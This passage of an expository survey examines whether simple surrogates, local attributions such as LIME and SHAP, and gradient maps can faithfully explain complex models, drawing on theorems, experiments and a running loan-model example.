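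The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints $y$. The explanation gives the probability of every possible output. Using Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, the proof arranges the outputs in alphabetical order along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a segment as long as its probability. A binary fraction inside $y$'s segment then identifies $y$, and takes about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ digits. The explanation, the fraction and a fixed decoder together make a program for $y$, so their total length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The bookkeeping term covers marking where the explanation ends and the fraction begins, and the constant covers the decoder and the interpretation program.

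Suppose an output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model gave it a probability of $2^{-200}$. The probability accounts for 200 bits and the bookkeeping for about 27, so the explanation must supply the remaining 9,773 or so. Ignoring the constant, that is about 1,400 characters at 7 bits each.

This requirement is mild, since 1,400 characters take little more than a minute to read. For a loan decision, the inequality requires nothing. A program can produce any text by simply printing it, so, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) notes, a text's complexity can't be much greater than its length. The complexity of "approve" is therefore a few dozen bits at most. Even for a long output, the inequality is easy to satisfy. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, then "the model always outputs the following", with the answer attached, is a completely faithful explanation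 for that prompt.

A global explanation has to cover every prompt, so, as Suzuki and Wang point out, it must be at least as long as any local explanation, up to a constant. Their proof gives a stronger bound if we treat a batch of prompts as a single input. For 1,000 prompts like the one above, whose answers have nothing in common, one explanation must contain about 9.8 million bits, or 1.4 million characters. That would take roughly 21 hours to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang use.

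### When the inequality has force

The required length depends on how far an output's complexity exceeds the model's surprise. Much of the complexity of real text may be unpredictable, such as a writer's choice among several good phrasings. Entropy measures this randomness, and no model's average surprise can be lower than the entropy of the correct outputs. If entropy replaces complexity in the inequality, it therefore holds for an explanation of any length and sets no minimum length. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and give a case where complexity and entropy differ. If the only correct output is one long string with no pattern, the entropy is zero because there is no randomness, but the complexity is about the length of the string. A model that predicts the string must contain it, and so must a completely faithful explanation.

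Language tasks resemble this case when they call for names, dates and facts that nobody could work out from the prompt. It is hard to say how much of a language model's skill is of this kind. Suzuki and Wang grant that probably nobody can calculate the average complexity of such a task. As evidence that it is high, they point out that programs did not generate text well until large language models arrived. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that no short program could do the task.

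The constant $c$ is a more serious weakness for explanations in ordinary language. It is negative, and in the proof its size includes three times the length of the interpretation program. That program can be small if explanations are written in a simple programming language, but for explanations in English it has to understand English, and the programs that do this well are language models with billions of weights. A constant of billions of bits would more than cancel the 10,000 bits in the example and the 9.8 million in the batch. Human readers also bring a great deal of knowledge to an explanation, so "It recites *Hamlet*" is both short and exact for anyone who has a copy of the play.

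Suzuki and Wang list two limits of their theorem. It covers only complete faithfulness, so it does not show how short an almost faithful explanation could be, and it does not account for how long a program takes to run. It does extend to a model's internal workings if one counts the internal numbers as part of the output. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should try to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that AI governance should assume explanations will be incomplete.

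### Simplicity depends on the language of explanation

Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any function by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to the other. Decision trees and scorecards are not general-purpose languages, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

The parity function is simple to describe, but no shallow decision tree can approximate it. Given twenty yes-or-no answers, it outputs "yes" if the number of yeses is odd. This takes one line of code, and most people could do it by hand in under a minute. A decision tree for it would ask about one answer at a time. If the tree is less than 20 questions deep, every path leaves at least one answer unexamined. Flipping that answer flips the parity, so exactly half the inputs that reach any leaf have an odd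 number of yeses, and the leaf is right half the time whatever it outputs. The whole tree is therefore right on exactly half of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, which is no better than random guessing. A perfect tree needs all 20 levels and 1,048,576 leaves.

An additive model does badly too, because no sum of single-feature curves correlates with parity when all inputs are equally likely. But a tree that can include the question "is the number of yeses odd?" needs only that one question. Likewise, the random forest might have a very small surrogate built from questions nobody has thought of, even if it has no small one built from questions about single columns.

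Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how the choice of questions affects the size of the tree. They fix a yes-or-no function and a set of permitted questions, then ask how deep a tree must be to match the function with at most a given error $\varepsilon$. The error is the probability of a mismatch under some distribution of inputs, and a limit on depth has to work for every distribution. They also assume that the set of questions has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a largest number of points that the questions can divide in every possible way. Under these conditions, exactly one of three things is true:

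1. For some distribution, there is an error below which no tree can go, however deep it is.
2. Trees can get as close as one likes under every distribution, but no formula based on the permitted error alone limits how deep they must be.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every permitted error.

Bressan and colleagues prove that there are no intermediate cases in which trees grow steadily deeper as the permitted error shrinks. If any limit on depth based on the error exists, a constant limit exists too, although a smaller error may require a different tree. For question sets with an infinite VC dimension, they show that a depth proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough in the third case, but leave open whether a constant depth would be. They also prove a version of the theorem for other measures of size, such as the size of a logical circuit.

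One example is a function that outputs "yes" inside a ball and "no" outside it. In two dimensions the ball is a disc, and a decision tree tests which side of a straight line a point lies on at each step. If only vertical lines are allowed, no tree can distinguish the disc's centre from a point directly above the disc, so the error is at least one half when those two points are the only inputs and are equally likely. If lines may run in any direction, a tree can approximate the disc as closely as desired with a polygon that has enough sides. But when nearly all the inputs lie very close to the disc's edge, a polygon with few sides gets many of them wrong, and no fixed number of sides is enough for every distribution of inputs.

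If no inputs fall in a ring around the disc, called a margin, a polygon whose boundary stays within that ring makes no errors, wherever the other inputs lie. For a disc of radius 1 and a ring 0.1 wide, 8 sides are enough, so the tree needs at most 8 questions. A ring 0.01 wide needs 23 sides. A person may therefore be able to explain a model exactly with a few simple questions if no inputs fall close to its decision boundary.

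The proof of the theorem depends on whether there is some fixed depth such that, for every distribution of inputs, a tree of that depth is right, say, 51% of the time. If there is, then for any finite sample of inputs, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a weighted mixture of such trees whose majority vote is right on every input in the sample. A limited number of trees drawn from the mixture is enough to keep the majority right. Attaching a copy of each tree to every leaf of the one before combines them into a single tree that takes their vote. The depth of this tree does not depend on the permitted error, and the finite VC dimension ensures that a tree of that depth which is right on a large enough sample is nearly right overall. If there is no such fixed depth, then for each depth there is a distribution on which every tree of that depth falls short of 51%. Bressan and colleagues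 combine these distributions into a single one for which no fixed depth is enough.

A fixed depth can still be large. Parity belongs to the third case because a tree 20 questions deep computes it exactly, even though that tree has over a million leaves. For the ball, the limit depends on the number of dimensions as well as the margin. With a margin of 0.1, 8 sides are enough in two dimensions, but twenty dimensions require more than 160 million flat faces.

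## How closely do simple surrogates imitate complex models in practice?

The proofs do not show how closely a short explanation can match the models that people actually train. Researchers have measured this since the mid-1990s, usually by fitting a small tree or formula to a larger model's outputs.

The lender's analyst fitted her surrogate to the forest's outputs on past applications. Many methods also invent inputs, run the black box on them, and add the results to the data for fitting. The extra data helps because each question in a tree splits the data into smaller groups. If the lender has 5,000 past applications and every question divides them evenly, about 310 reach each branch after four questions and only about five after ten. Past applications are limited, but the lender can run the forest on as many invented ones as it likes.

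### Growing a tree from a model's outputs

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that imitates a neural network with a decision tree. It starts with a single leaf and repeatedly replaces a leaf with a question. To choose which leaf $n$ to replace, it calculates

$$\text{priority}(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

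where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. A leaf with 20% of the inputs and 90% agreement has a priority of 0.02. A leaf with 5% of the inputs and 50% agreement has a priority of 0.025, so TREPAN expands it first.

Before choosing a question, TREPAN generates inputs that would reach the leaf until it has at least 1,000 examples, and runs the network on them. A question may combine several conditions, such as whether an applicant shows at least two of three warning signs. The tree stops growing when the network gives nearly all the inputs at each leaf the same output, or when the tree has 15 questions. Craven and Shavlik compared the results with trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned from the true answers.

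| Data set | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The tree and the network disagreed about one heart patient in 17 and one promoter sequence in seven. These figures slightly overstate how closely the trees imitate the networks, because two accurate models agree on many cases without either imitating the other. On the voting data, the network was correct on 92.2% of cases and the tree on 90.8%, so they had to agree on at least 83%.

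TREPAN's trees were short, with 9 to 12 questions on average. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN used 10 questions and C4.5 used 155, although TREPAN's 10 contained 36 conditions in total. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The invented inputs probably helped, since C4.5 had only a handful of examples to guide its choice of deeper questions.

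TREPAN draws each feature separately when it generates an input, so it could produce a 22-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fitted a mixture of bell curves to the training data, which preserves some of the links between features. They drew new inputs directly from the region that leads to each node of the tree. An earlier method by Breiman and Shang drew inputs from the whole input space and discarded those that didn't reach the node, which left few for the deeper nodes.

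On six classification tasks, their trees agreed with the black box with F1 scores between 0.842 and 0.997. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.) In every task they tried, the trees imitated the black box more closely than trees fitted only to its outputs on the training inputs. The closeness of the match depended heavily on the black box. For predictions of students' grades, out of 20 points, the typical gap between tree and black box was about 0.6 points for a random forest and 2.1 points for a neural network trained on the same data.

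Bastani and colleagues also extracted ten trees from one forest, using 20,000 invented inputs for each question. On average, two of these trees had the same question in 67% of corresponding positions, compared with 25% for Breiman and Shang's method. Two analysts using the same forest and algorithm could therefore get noticeably different explanations.

A rough surrogate can still expose a serious mistake. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included a column that gave the time until it returned. They extracted ten trees of only seven nodes each, and the illegitimate column appeared in all ten and at the top of six. A surrogate is less reliable as evidence that a model does *not* depend on something. Gender was missing from three of the ten trees they extracted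 from forests that predicted grades, yet the forests behind those three gave male and female students average predictions that differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points.

### Closer surrogates tend to be longer

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict death or dependency from 25 clinical facts. They also made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could run the 32 models on any inputs but could not look inside them, and it wrote a formula to imitate each one. Liu and Yang scored the formulas with

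$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2}{\text{variance of } f(x)}$$

where $f$ is the black box and $g$ the surrogate. A perfect imitation scores 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the black box's average scores 0.

GPT-6 Astra's formulas scored 0.976 on average, and a standard formula that an analyst might use scored 0.959. GPT-6 Astra's formulas left 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 4.1% for the analyst's formula, but they were about three times as long, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Since people struggled to anticipate the predictions of an apartment model with eight weights, few could follow either formula as a whole. Neural networks were again the hardest to imitate. GPT-6 Astra's formulas scored 0.941 for them, and the average gap between formula and network was large enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%.

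Engineers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a practice called distillation, to get faster predictions rather than to understand the large model. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, distilled a large neural network for tabular data into XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many trees. Across 153 data sets, the copies kept 96.5% of the original's AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, which is about 55% of the original's AUC, and the copies kept about 92% of the original's advantage over guessing. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), copies made of many trees kept 98.8% to 99.6% of the AUC, and small neural networks kept about 90%.

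These percentages don't measure fidelity, because two models can have the same AUC and still disagree about individual patients. The copies are also faster than the original models, but they contain too many trees for a person to read.

### What an average hides

The lender's surrogate matched the forest far less often for self-employed borrowers than it did on average. A surrogate with 95% fidelity can disagree with the model on every member of a group that makes up 5% of cases. If the lender's forest refuses only 5% of applicants, for example, a surrogate that approves everybody has 95% fidelity but gets every refusal wrong. Some researchers guard against this by calculating fidelity separately for each output, according to *Unifying VXAI*.

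Just as much can be hidden when $R^2$ is high. Some of the flaws that Liu and Yang planted lowered the predicted risk for one small group of patients, by enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. The group might be patients over 75 with two particular symptoms, and the analyst's formula has no terms for arbitrary combinations like that. The formula otherwise closely matched the logistic regressions, the simplest of the four kinds of model, and its $R^2$ for them never fell below 0.968, even on the flawed copies. GPT-6 Astra searched for flaws as well as writing formulas, and found the planted one in 69 of 72 attempts.

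Surrogates are especially likely to imitate a model poorly for small groups. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that when one group dominates the data, a single fitted model follows that group and represents the others poorly. A surrogate limited to a few questions cannot also cover the exceptions. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, intensive care and re-arrest. Gaps in fidelity between groups defined by sex or race reached 7%, and fidelity for a disadvantaged group was as much as 21% below the overall figure. Giving neglected groups more weight when fitting the surrogate narrowed the gaps in some cases but did not remove them.

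These errors can also make a black box look fairer than it is. Suppose half the lender's applicants are women, and the forest approves 70% of men and 50% of women. A surrogate copies every decision about men, but approves 60% of women by accepting some whom the forest refused. Its fidelity is 95%, yet it shows a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the distortion in the gap always equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, where approving someone the forest refused counts as +1 and refusing someone it approved counts as −1. If the surrogate had also refused an equal number of women whom the forest approved, its fidelity would have been only 90%, but it would have shown the correct gap.

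A surrogate can have high fidelity but be significantly less unfair than the black box it supposedly explains. *Fairwashing* (2019) uses its title as the term for such cases. A company could choose a surrogate like this on purpose.

### Missing what makes the model good

The small part of a complex model's behavior that a surrogate misses may be the reason for using the complex model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against those outputs. Against the actual costs, $R^2$ was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs, and 0.67 for the surrogate.

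No linear surrogate could have kept the network's advantage, because the ordinary linear model is already the best linear fit to the costs. The surrogate missed 8% of the network's variance, which is roughly as large as that whole advantage. The surrogate's large shortfall against the ordinary linear model is harder to explain. If both were the best possible linear fits on the same data, these figures would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98. A well-trained network should not be so easy to improve, so part of the shortfall may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

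TREPAN's trees, in contrast, were more accurate than trees trained on the true answers. This may be because a tree benefits from many invented examples, while a linear model with a few weights needs much less data.

Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using data from the middle 80% of the income range, and then tested it on the poorest and richest tenths. The linear surrogate's $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest tenth, but 0.29 in the poorest. The network predicted prices better than the surrogate in the middle but worse in the richest tenth, although the surrogate's fidelity was nearly the same in both.

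### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A surrogate that works on last year's applicants may fail on next year's. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this problem in small language models by simplifying part of a network and running the simplified version alongside the original (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023).

The networks trained on 200,000 strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. They had to predict closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions back. The original networks were perfect on test strings that repeated arrangements from the training data with different types of bracket, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

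Friedman and colleagues studied a network that finds matching brackets by comparing lists of numbers that represent positions in the string. They kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most on the training data, a standard way to simplify a network for study. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original still got almost all the answers right but the simplified network often differed from it, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled them.

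Another simplification had the opposite effect. The network normally spreads its attention over several earlier positions, but Friedman and colleagues made it use only the highest-scoring one. The simplified network matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting.

The simplified lists seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer ones. A feature that accounts for little of the variation in familiar data can still be essential in unusual cases. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar data when simplifying might narrow the gap, but this works only for changes that somebody has anticipated.

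A similar pattern appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. The networks learned from Java functions, and the simplified versions matched them less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest when a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying a single component reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar data do not always make the simplified versions less accurate imitations. The networks were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying several at once could produce larger gaps.

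Chlenski and colleagues found that their surrogates agreed on answers more than on which sentences mattered. For large language models, they therefore recommend testing a surrogate at the level of analysis at which one intends to use it.

### Trees that match a forest exactly

For a forest, an analyst can avoid all these gaps by insisting on the same output for every possible input. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, developed an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with this property. The thresholds in a forest's questions cut the space of inputs into boxes, and the forest's output is constant inside each box. If every box in a region $R$ has the same output, one leaf is enough. Otherwise the smallest possible depth is

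$$D(R) = 1 + \min_{\text{splits of } R} \ \max\big\{D(R_{\text{left}}),\, D(R_{\text{right}})\big\}$$

The algorithm applies this rule to smaller and smaller regions and stores each result so it never solves the same region twice.

The number of boxes grows very fast. With ten thresholds in each of its forty columns, the lender's forest would have $11^{40}$ boxes, or about $4.5 \times 10^{41}$. Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a practical time. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard.

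They tested the algorithm on small forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. The table shows the average number of leaves.

| Data set | Forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
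| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

On three data sets, the tree that matches the forest exactly with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest, so those forests were more complicated than they needed to be. On the breast cancer data set, the tree is over fourteen times larger than the forest and took 23 minutes to find. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still guarantees an exact match but not the smallest tree, and its trees had about 20% more leaves than necessary.

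Exact trees can grow so large because a single tree has to track many votes at once. Suppose a forest has 21 trees, each with one yes-or-no question about a different column, and takes a majority vote. The forest has 42 leaves, and a person could apply it by counting votes until one answer has eleven. The smallest equivalent tree has 705,432 leaves, because it needs separate branches for the different orders in which the yes and no votes can come in.

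When a single tree matches a forest exactly, many of its leaves cover combinations of features that no training record contains, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues pruned their shallowest trees by removing every split that had no training record on one side. This cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while accuracy on new cases fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on combinations missing from the training records, and a new applicant may have one of them.

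The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) explains that the difficulty of exact agreement depends on the kinds of model involved. A computer can quickly check whether two trees are equivalent by comparing their leaves, but checking a tree against a forest is NP-hard. Another option is to remove as many trees from the forest as possible and reweight the remaining trees' votes so that no output changes. In principle, this imposes a constraint for every possible input. Emine and colleagues (2025) start with a few constraints, search for an input on which the smaller forest differs from the original, add a constraint for it, and repeat until no such input exists.

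Later methods relax the guarantee to remove more trees. Yajima and Matsui (2026) require exact agreement only in a region of plausible inputs, and Akkerman and colleagues (2026) require it only for plausible inputs on which the original forest is also confident. Vidal and colleagues believe that a simpler model typically cannot match a neural network exactly.

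## Can explanations of single decisions be combined into one of the whole model?

Because small surrogate models often fail to match a complex model everywhere, many researchers explain one decision at a time. A refused applicant mainly needs to know how the lender's forest treats people like her. A regulator, who wants to know how it treats everyone, might hope to combine thousands of these explanations. Whether this works depends on what each explanation contains.

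### Fitting a small model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain one output, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a document, and runs the black box $f$ on each copy. It then looks for the linear model $g$ that makes this sum smallest:

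$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which words the copy keeps, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The weight $\pi_x$ makes close copies count most. A copy at distance $\sigma$ counts 37% as much as the original, and a copy at twice that distance counts less than 2%. LIME also limits $g$ to a few features, such as ten words, so that people can read it.

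Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on book and DVD review classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of those words. The researchers also used it to explain a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

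The user's choice of $\sigma$ can change the explanation. Suppose the forest rejects an applicant whose debts take 45% of her income, but approves copies of her record with debts below 40%. If LIME uses only copies with debts between 43% and 47%, the forest rejects all of them and debt gets a weight of zero. If the copies range from 30% to 60%, debt gets a large weight, even though both lines fit their own neighbourhoods correctly.

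### Dividing an output among features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output.

Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when one knows only the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in a set $F$, the share of feature $i$ is

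$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, measuring how much the average changes when feature $i$ is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

Suppose the lender has two models that predict the risk of default from whether a borrower has missed a payment and whether they have high debts. Half of all borrowers have missed a payment, half have high debts, and the two facts are independent.

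| Predicted risk | Neither problem | Missed payment only | High debts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 80% |

In model B, each problem adds a fixed amount to the risk. In model A, the two problems interact, and together they add far more than the sum of their separate effects. The average risk is 45% in both models.

We start with model A and an applicant who has both problems. Learning about her missed payment raises the average from 45% to 55%, halfway between 30% and 80%. Learning about her debts then adds 25 points, bringing it to 80%. In the other order, the debts add 15 points and the missed payment adds 20. Averaging over the two orders gives the missed payment (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points and the debts (25 + 15)/2 = 20. Added to the 45% average, these make up her 80%.

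Model B gives her the same SHAP values, 15 and 20, but the best course for her differs between the models. If she pays off her debts, her risk falls to 30% in model A and 40% in model B. If the missed payment then drops off her record, her risk stays at 30% in model A but falls to 10% in model B. The two SHAP values leave out the interaction, so they don't show the effect of any change she might make.

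A feature's number also depends on the applicant. An applicant with a missed payment but low debts gets 5 points for the missed payment in model A, not 15. Even 5 is odd, since model A gives people with low debts the same 30% risk whether or not they missed a payment. The 5 points come from the averages, which include people with high debts.

Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only method of this additive kind with three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SHAP is unique only after the analyst has chosen $v$. If we compare our first applicant with a person who has neither problem, rather than the average borrower, model A gives her 20 points for the missed payment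 and 30 for the debts.

Lundberg and Lee define $v$ through averages over people who share the known features, but they often simplify the calculation by treating features as independent. When features are related, this runs the model on combinations that never occur. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that the model's outputs for such combinations may be misleading because it had little or no similar training data. The number of feature subsets is also a problem. Forty features have about 1.1 trillion subsets, so analysts usually estimate SHAP values from a sample.

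SHAP values also describe the model rather than the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP and LIME among many methods that give importance to "suppressors", features with no statistical relation to the outcome. Suppose a model estimates body weight from a scale reading and the weight of a person's clothes. The clothes' weight may be unrelated to body weight, but the model needs to subtract it from the reading. A non-zero SHAP value for clothes describes this model correctly, but it would mislead someone looking for causes of obesity.

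### Why local explanations do not add up

The simplest way to combine local explanations is to average them, but effects in opposite directions can then cancel. Suppose ten years in the same job raises the forest's score by 20 points for employees and lowers it by 20 for the self-employed. If the two groups are equally large, the average effect is zero. Averaging the sizes of the effects gives 20, which shows that the feature matters but not for whom or in which direction.

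Keeping the explanations separate avoids this problem, but then the regulator needs to know where each one applies. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, a good fit near one input does not imply a good fit elsewhere. A LIME explanation lists weights but doesn't specify the range of inputs they apply to. The regulator can tell from $\sigma$ which copies counted most in the fit, but not how far from the applicant the fit remains good.

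There may also be far too many neighbourhoods. A single number exactly explains a forest's output inside any one of its boxes, but the lender's forest could have $11^{40}$ boxes. Many neighbouring boxes may share an output, so fewer explanations would be needed, but no method can rely on this for every model. Most of the earlier smooth functions built from a million cones need about a million bits to describe, and splitting the description into local pieces does not reduce that total.

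A few explanations can still reveal a flaw that affects most inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same predictions, that number fell to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. For models with many features, the researchers proposed choosing a small set of explanations that together cover the features that matter most often. A small set, however it is chosen, can fail to reveal a flaw that affects only a few inputs, unless one of those inputs is among those explained.

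### Letting a few local models stand for the rest

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, tried to combine local explanations into a working model of the whole. Their method starts with a large set of local explanations, typically 500, each of which can itself make predictions. It tests every explanation on every item in the data and counts an item as covered if the explanation's error is below a chosen tolerance. It then selects explanations one at a time, adding whichever most improves a combination of coverage and average error.

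Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this step-by-step procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best score for a set of that size. On four data sets where the researchers could calculate the best coverage, the procedure's coverage was within about 4% of it on average.

Across twelve data sets, about five local models often matched the black box on new data as closely as the full set of 500 did, and sometimes more closely. In one case, four local models summarised a forest of decision trees that distinguished two kinds of particle jet in simulated collisions. Their weights agreed with physical theory; for example, wide jets counted as a sign of gluons.

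This shows that many local explanations are redundant, but not that five are enough to describe a model completely. Even the full set of 500 is only an approximation. When the researchers chose five out of 100 LIME explanations, the five covered 78% to 86% of the items on average, depending on the data set. Coverage is also a generous measure, because an item counts as covered if any of the five fits it, and finding out which one fits requires the black box's output. For a new item, ExplainReduce uses the local model assigned to the most similar item in the training data, so a person who had only the five formulas would not know which to use.

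On census income data, a single linear model fitted to the whole black box had a lower average error on new data than the full sets of local explanations, although it fit only about 60% of the people well. A global surrogate like this can therefore be the better choice for some purposes, even when local explanations fit more people well.

### What attributions cannot reveal about behaviour

SHAP values for one applicant could not distinguish models A and B. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output:

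$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if the numbers it gives for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the numbers it gives for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The difficulty arises even in models with one feature. Suppose debts are spread evenly between 0% and 100% of income, and the applicant's debts are 40% of hers. One model's score is 100 minus the debt percentage. A second model's score is 20 plus the percentage for debts up to 50%, and a flat 55 above that. Both models give her a score of 60 and have an average score of 50, so every complete method must assign +10 to her debts in both. But if she reduces her debts to 30%, her score rises to 70 in the first model and falls to 50 in the second.

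The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes that the available models include ones that behave differently near the applicant but compensate for the difference elsewhere, and that some of the data lies outside her neighbourhood. Neural networks easily meet the first condition. Under these assumptions, no rule for inferring local behaviour from the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing. If a rule detects a real effect at least 90% of the time for every model that has one, then for some model without the effect it will wrongly report one at least 90% of the time.

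This is a worst-case result, and ordinary models might be easier. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have also seen many cases in which interpretability methods failed in practice.

The theorem does not apply if the reader knows that the model is linear. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP scores each feature as its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a reader who knows the average can recover the weight. If a model is smooth, its gradient gives, by definition, the effect of very small changes in the features. For larger changes, the lender can alter the record and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once people have defined exactly what they want to know, such repeated runs can outperform more complex attribution methods.

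### Smoother explanations of a rougher model

For most image networks, the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every pixel, produces a map that looks like noise. Popular methods such as SmoothGrad produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients, so it combines local explanations on a small scale.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the grain comes from the network rather than from an error in the map. Most of these networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its sharp corner lets the network's output change abruptly, and the gradient reflects these changes. An averaged map therefore explains a smoother network than the one in use.

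They measure complexity by expected frequency, which is higher when a map has more fine detail. The explanation gap is the difference between the gradients of the actual network and those of its smoother stand-in. The stand-in usually isn't available as a separate model, so they estimate the gap from how much a method changes the expected frequency. The table gives results, multiplied by 10,000, for small image networks. The GradCAM method builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network.

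| Method | ReLU network: complexity | ReLU network: gap | Smooth network: complexity | Smooth network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

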